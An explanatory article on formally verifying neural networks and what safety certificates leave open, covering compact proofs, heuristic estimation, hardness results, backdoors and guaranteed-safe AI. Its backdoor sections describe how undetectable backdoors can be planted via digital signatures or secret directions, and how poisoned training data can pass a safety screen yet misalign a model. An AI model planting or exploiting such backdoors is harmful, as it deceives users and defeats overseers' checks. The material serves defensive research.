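The transformers that find the largest number have no feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of any chat model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a feed-forward layer in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had explained the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 neurons computed one from the other.

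Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Standard results limit how far a sum of rectangles can be from the area under a curve, so a proof can bound the error from the weights without running the layer on all 3,481 input pairs.

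For the main part of the calculation, this bound was between 48 and 70 percent of the size of the integral, while the true error was 3 to 5 percent. Any bound below 100 percent is somewhat informative, but these are more than ten times too high. One reason is that overestimates of the area in one place partly cancel underestimates in the next, and Yip and colleagues had no quick way to calculate how much.

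### Attempts on language models

In these studies, people had to work out each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared list of features. If the description is off by at most ε before a layer, the layer's Lipschitz constant is K, and the features fail to predict the layer's effect by at most t, the error afterwards is at most

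Kε + t.

With K = 2 and t = 0.1, an initially perfect description could be off by 102 after ten layers. The method produced a meaningful bound for a single feed-forward layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, but none for the whole model.

Much of the error in a feed-forward layer comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The researchers penalised this when they trained the crosscoder. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30 to 80 percent, while the error in reconstructing the model's vectors rose by about 20 percent. The bounds for the whole model were still meaningless.

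Other researchers give the circuit to an automatic solver. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model over a continuous range of inputs. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani applies a solver to language tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani's proofs cover four properties:

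- The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- Irrelevant changes to the text don't alter the choice.
- Every connection in the circuit is necessary for at least one prompt.
- Small changes to the circuit's final vector don't alter the choice.

The test for the last property is exact and works as it did for the toy classifier. If the correct token leads the other token by m points, and the absolute differences between their output weights add up to D, the certified radius for each coordinate is m/D.

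The proofs apply to three kinds of object:

| Object of the proof | What Somani proved | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits in a model with about 8,000 parameters | all four properties, for quotes and brackets | 128 per task |
| A rebuilt quote circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 | all four properties | 1,280 prompts |
| A small network that imitates a bracket circuit | a short program makes the same choices | a limited set of simplified inputs |

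The solver directly checked circuits from a trained network only in the smallest model. In the larger model, Somani first looked for small circuits that always made the right choice. One bracket circuit was right on all the prompts used to select it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. A later version was right on all 512 new prompts, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

Somani therefore rebuilt the quote circuit, replacing two attention heads with short programs that select tokens by type and position. Further training adjusted only how those heads read and write vectors. The final circuit uses one of the two rebuilt heads, along with the token embeddings and the first feed-forward layer. The full set of proofs took 67 seconds, and the smallest certified radius was 0.015.

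These proofs don't show how the original model closes quotations. When Somani removed both original heads, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it must have had another way to do the task. The proofs also compare only the two quotation marks, not the rest of the vocabulary. In the last row of the table, the proof is about the imitation, so it applies to the original circuit only where the two make the same choices. The same method also caught an error when the solver found an input on which the proposed program for a quote circuit and the imitation disagreed.

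In the larger model, knowing the mechanism makes each case easier to solve, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases as it does in a compact proof, because the solver handles the prompts one at a time. Attention multiplies variables together, which made direct encodings of the original circuits too hard to solve. In the small model, removing normalisation and replacing attention with programs cut the constraints per connection from about 113,000 to 31,000.

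### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest that giving up worst-case guarantees may be one way to get around compounding errors. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, is developing this approach. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call it heuristic argument in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Its basic rule is to treat quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.

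Suppose two conditions each hold for 10 percent of inputs, and a model fails when both hold. Without more information, we can only prove that the failure rate is between 0 and 10 percent. A heuristic argument that treats the conditions as independent gives an estimate of 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). If an analysis of the weights then shows that the conditions have a covariance of 0.05, the estimate rises to 6 percent. New information can raise or lower such an estimate, but it can't make a proved bound false.

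The method also works on the small network from earlier, y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x). If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average of the first ReLU is 1.083 and that of the second is 0.399, so the average of y is 0.684, with no sampling needed. The dependency that made the interval bound too wide does not affect this result, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages.

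In deeper networks, the inputs to later layers are no longer normally distributed, and the dependencies between them matter. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track averages, covariances and higher-order measures of how far each layer's values depart from a normal distribution. They tested this on networks with random weights and no attention. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations.

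The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. That many samples would usually include no such event. However, one version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The theoretical guarantee also concerns only the average error over random networks, so it doesn't limit the error for any particular network.

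Training makes the problem harder because it creates dependencies that random weights don't have. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that the estimator would need extra "advice" on which dependencies to track, updated at every training step. Nobody has built such an estimator yet. The center's *Competing with sampling* explains that people don't need to understand the advice, as long as an algorithm can use it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) likewise argues that heuristic arguments might work where there is no compact explanation that people can understand.

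Even tiny trained networks are hard to analyze. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, several of which find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the 10-parameter version, researchers calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand a 32-parameter version. For a 432-parameter version, they identified what some neurons compute but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy well. The Center would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does. The smallest GPT-2 has nearly 300,000 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network.

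Compact proofs have produced useful accuracy bounds only for small networks trained on artificial tasks, and heuristic estimates have beaten sampling mainly on untrained networks. Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems but cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He gives the Center about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the Center's work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

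## Which safety questions does a certificate leave open?

Even if verifiers improved enough to handle a full-size chat model, a model with a valid certificate could still do harm. The certified property might be a poor substitute for safety, or the model might react to a trigger outside the certified inputs. The harm might also come from what happens after the model writes its answer. Some properties may remain unproven because proving them takes too much computation.

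### When the oracle is wrong

A certificate about answers is only as good as its oracle. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that even for code security, a fairly technical property, no program can give the right verdict on all code. For one prompt, the following holds:

P(harmful answer) ≤ P(oracle rejects the answer) + P(harmful answer that the oracle accepts).

The certificate limits only how often the model gives answers that the oracle flags, not how often it gives harmful answers that the oracle misses. Suppose the oracle is a list of forbidden words and a verifier proves that the model uses one with probability at most 0.1 percent. If 2 percent of answers are harmful without containing a listed word, up to 2.1 percent may be harmful in total. Lowering the proven 0.1 percent to one in a million would still leave about 2 percent of answers harmful.

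Whether an answer is safe can depend on information outside it, such as who is asking. An answer that gives the maximum adult dose of a medicine is useful to an adult but dangerous if the reader is treating a child. An oracle that takes only the answer as input must classify it the same way in both cases.

An oracle can be useful without matching harm exactly. If it rejects every harmful answer, along with many harmless ones, the second term is zero and the certificate covers harm itself. A bank could get such a guarantee by restricting its chatbot to a list of 500 messages that staff have approved. But people use chat models largely for questions nobody anticipated, which no such list covers. Certifying narrow properties, such as never revealing an address from a given file, is a workable compromise if the developer doesn't present it as proof of general safety.

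### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Guy Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a linear specification is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. Whether a fast method exists is the unsolved P versus NP question.

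A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as

1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

The result is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 for the other seven combinations. A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the construction adds a term for each variable:

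2·ReLU(a − 0.5) + 2·ReLU(0.5 − a).

This term reaches 1 only when a is exactly 0 or 1. With n variables and m clauses, the sum of all the terms can reach n + m exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below n + m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

This result concerns the hardest cases. The best tool in the 2026 competition settled 94 percent of its tasks, because practical networks rarely encode logic puzzles.

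### What the October 2026 refutation changes

NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow the best method must be. For that, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, which holds that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with algorithms that take

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

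steps, an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n. Any lower bound that relied on the hypothesis has lost that support. NP-completeness never relied on it.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the affected bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. It uses the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which no algorithm solves every formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above zero. The result also applies to the construction above, because the network grows only in proportion to the formula. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no verifier can settle every linear specification for ReLU networks of size L in 2^(L^0.99) steps.

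The new algorithms won't speed up verifiers in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's method and calculated how large a formula must be before the method overtakes the best earlier ones. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the formula would need about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, it would need an estimated 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

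The speed-up doesn't automatically carry over to other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that it extends to those that can be translated into 3-SAT with almost no growth in the number of variables. A translation that needs n log n variables already loses the gain. A network with n ReLUs can have around n² weights, so a translation that uses even one variable per weight would lose it too.

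### Hardness results for transformers

For transformers, theorists usually study satisfiability, the question of whether any text makes the model accept. A verifier can use this question to look for a text that violates a specification. The answer depends heavily on the model's precision and type of attention. Many of the proofs use "hard" attention, which reads only the highest-scoring positions instead of taking a softmax average.

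*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders with several levels of precision. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies models whose attention picks a single position.

| Type of transformer | Length of text | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic, hard attention | unlimited | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
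| Precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length | unlimited | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Same models as above | up to a stated limit | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Fixed number of bits | unlimited | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Attention to one position, also with fixed precision | unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

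No program can answer an undecidable problem correctly in every case, however long it runs. Problems in the NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE rows are decidable, but the time or memory needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially. In the third row, the difficulty depends on how the user writes the limit. A limit of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, so a short question can allow very long texts.

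*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) gives another undecidable case, for models without position signals whose attention averages over tied positions. The proofs for the undecidable and EXPSPACE-complete rows of the table translate tiling puzzles into transformers. They don't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they would hold even if it were false.

Bergsträßer and colleagues show how the only texts a small transformer accepts can be hard to find. The transformer accepts a text only if it consists of blocks numbered 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on, with a symbol after each number, and neighbouring symbols match. Each digit added to the numbers doubles the number of blocks but barely enlarges the transformer. Further rules can make the shortest accepted text doubly exponentially long, so a search through shorter texts would find nothing.

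Deployed chat models read texts of limited length with limited precision, which makes their satisfiability decidable in principle. Sälzer and colleagues also note that these theorems don't apply directly to existing transformer verifiers, because those verifiers are incomplete. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that researchers have done little work on transformers. Verifiers are currently limited to a few layers because their bounds on attention are loose, and nothing in the theory suggests that this limit can't be exceeded.

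### Does a trilemma rule out verified alignment?

Agarwal (2026) claims in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A procedure can have any two of these three properties. An exact solver, for example, is sound and complete but may take exponential time. Agarwal calls a system aligned if it scores high enough on some mathematically defined objective over all possible inputs, and a procedure tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

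The first part of the argument relies on the NP-completeness of ReLU verification and on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no program can decide a non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. The second part is that a fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that takes a number from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 whenever that number is above a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Versions with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input there can't tell them apart.

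However, Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. Anyone who has this classifier can read θ, compare it with 0.05 in one step, and always get the right answer. The argument about queries therefore limits testers who see only outputs, but not methods that analyse the weights, such as interval bounds, which cover infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. The argument also doesn't establish the barrier independent of NP-completeness that Agarwal claims, because if P equalled NP, a fast verifier could settle linear specifications for ReLU networks from the weights alone.

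Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with 32 ReLUs whose output should be at least 0.5 everywhere on a square of inputs. Interval bounds proved this for a region covering 49 percent of the square, but not for regions covering 64 percent or more. Agarwal treats the failure on the whole square as the predicted loss of completeness. But the network was right on only 95 percent of a grid of test points, so the property may be false near the edge. If so, a complete verifier could not prove it either.

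The half of the argument based on hardness results is sounder, but it supports a narrower claim than the headline one. Some non-trivial properties are easy to check, such as whether a model with fixed decoding gives the right answer to one particular prompt. If P and NP differ, no fast verifier can settle every linear specification for every ReLU network. But a developer needs a proof for only one network, and can train that network to be easier to verify.

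Rice's theorem requires models that can carry out any computation, given enough time and space. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that idealised softmax transformers can do this if they write out intermediate steps. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed models strictly speaking can't, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. Rice's theorem also covers ordinary software, but programmers still prove that a particular sorting program sorts every list.

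Agarwal recommends that a safety claim state which inputs and which specification it covers, and with what error. This advice is sound even without the trilemma. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. As Agarwal notes, this figure describes results on an internal set of test prompts and does not bound behaviour on other prompts.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

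A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a company training a classifier for a client can plant a backdoor that the client has no practical way of detecting.

One way to plant a backdoor in any classifier uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check one with a public key. The attacker adds a small component that reads one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier. A loan applicant who pays the attacker might then get approved by changing only a few unimportant digits in the application.

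A classifier can be altered so that nobody without a secret key can efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the altered behavior is triggered by a valid signature, and one string in 2¹²⁸ is valid, a trillion random tests would have a chance of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ of triggering it. A statistical certificate based on those tests would be correct, because failures on random inputs are that rare, but it would offer no protection from the key holder, who can cause a failure every time.

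An inspector with access to the weights might notice the added component. The researchers' other construction withstands even this inspection, but they prove it only for simple networks with a random first layer. One version computes

h(x) = the sign of the sum over i of wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Honest training draws the vectors gᵢ at random and then learns the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the prediction. If two terms of the sum are 0.8 and −0.3, the total changes from 0.5 to −0.5. An inspector would have to solve lattice problems to tell the two distributions apart, and cryptographers rely on these problems for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

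Undetectable backdoors limit what an efficient verifier can certify. Suppose an honest training method produces only robust classifiers, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from backdoored versions in which every input has an adversarial example nearby. An efficient verifier that certified the honest classifiers would also certify the backdoored ones, so it would be unsound. A sound, efficient verifier may therefore be unable to certify a network even when it is robust. A valid local certificate still rules out every trigger within its radius, but it does not cover larger changes or inputs elsewhere.

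Randomized smoothing has a similar limit. Adding noise to the input and averaging the model's answers can disable a backdoor whose trigger is much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another attack, which corrupts the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input so that averaging them gives a stable but wrong result.

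One paper's defence removes backdoors without detecting them, by querying the model at random inputs instead of inputs near the original. For example, a program that adds numbers modulo 10 might be sabotaged for the sum 3 + 4. The user picks a random number, such as 5, and asks for 3 + 5, which is 8, and 4 − 5, which is 9. The program then adds 8 and 9 and gives the correct answer, 7, without being asked for 3 + 4. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking a majority vote makes errors rare, provided the program is right on most inputs. The paper proves similar results for labels that nearly follow a linear or polynomial function. It is hard to see what comparable rule could connect the right answers to different chat prompts.

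Undetectable backdoors need a malicious trainer, which is the best argument against worrying about them. A developer who trains a model in-house and controls the random numbers used in training isn't exposed to the hidden-direction attack, but a company that downloads someone else's weights might be. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) calls this construction a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

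### Flagging triggers and poisoned data

A defender can also check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game. The attacker picks a function, is given a random trigger, and changes the function's output on that trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which it received.

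A defender can use the function's answers on other inputs to predict what the original function would have answered on a given input. If the actual answer differs, the input is suspicious. This works efficiently for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size. Their positive results also depend on the trigger being random, since an attacker who could choose it freely could hide it too easily.

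An attacker who can only tamper with the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a secret rule that enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Because training on those examples is a way to learn the rule, a defender with the weights and equally many labeled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. The argument extends to poisoned preference comparisons.

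Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attackers' models recognised it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions did so with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers through a random key, neither did better than guessing.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko also searched the backdoored model automatically for likely examples. For triggers that required several strings to appear together, reconstruction worked with up to eight strings but failed in most runs with ten.

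Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, even if the data contains no secret rule. Screening the data is therefore no substitute for examining the trained model.

### When the model acts

A certificate about the text of a command also leaves open whether the command is safe to run. This matters for agents, which are models that carry out actions such as running commands or sending messages. The same command to delete a folder is harmless if there is a backup and serious if the folder holds the only copy of its files.

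In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called "Guaranteed Safe AI" that includes the surroundings in the proof. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable outcomes, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or limits the probability that it fails. If the proven limit is δ, and the world model misjudges the probability of an unacceptable outcome by at most e, then

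real risk ≤ δ + e.

The main objection concerns e, because a proof about a model of the world can't establish how accurate that model is. Suppose δ is one in a million, and the only evidence about the real system is 299 random trials without an unacceptable outcome. Those trials show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below 1 percent. To rely on the much smaller δ, the developer needs separate evidence that e is small.

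Engineers already work with this limitation. They used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain bugs in the code but didn't cover a defective transistor or the physics of the landing.

Some threats may be too complex to model. Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body, which is far beyond current biology, and having detailed data about the body's starting state. Defenders of the proposal answer that its examples are narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and a chip that stops working outside a permitted area. These proofs are much more plausible because they mostly require modeling a machine. But the narrower aim brings back the specification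 gap, because a new pathogen may not be on the list of prohibited ones.

Users also need to know that the proof applies to the system they are using. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see which weights are running on the server. Supporters suggest sensors that erase a device's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Users then have to trust the sensor and the people who inspected it, though this may be easier than trusting every part of the system.

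### Proving the software around the model

Conventional software avoids several of these problems. Programming languages can have exact mathematical rules, and properties such as "never reads outside its memory" have exact definitions. The obstacle to verification has mostly been labour. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

AI has greatly reduced that labour. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. The proofs for one library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

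A user can trust such a proof without trusting Claude, because a separate program checks every step. The check also catches anything a model hides in the code it writes, if the hidden behaviour violates the proven property. But the property has to be the right one. A library proven free of memory errors could still send passwords to a stranger. The RISC-V result also doesn't cover multithreaded programs or inputs above the size limit.

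These advances answer only part of the objection to Guaranteed Safe AI. Critics already expected AI to help write proofs. They doubted that it would help enough with modelling the physical world before it became dangerous, and proofs about software libraries don't resolve that doubt.

Verified software can still limit what an agent does without any proof about the agent's network. Suppose every payment has to go through a small program that blocks spending above $100 a day. If the program is proven to enforce that limit and the agent has no other way to pay, the limit holds for any prompt, weights or backdoor. The network can be any size because the proof is only about the payment program.

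Using a program to enforce limits on an agent's actions is probably the most practical way to get deterministic guarantees for large models today, but it only works for actions the program can recognise. A payment program can enforce a $100 limit, but it can't detect whether a $90 payment goes to a fraudster. It also can't control what the agent persuades a person to do.
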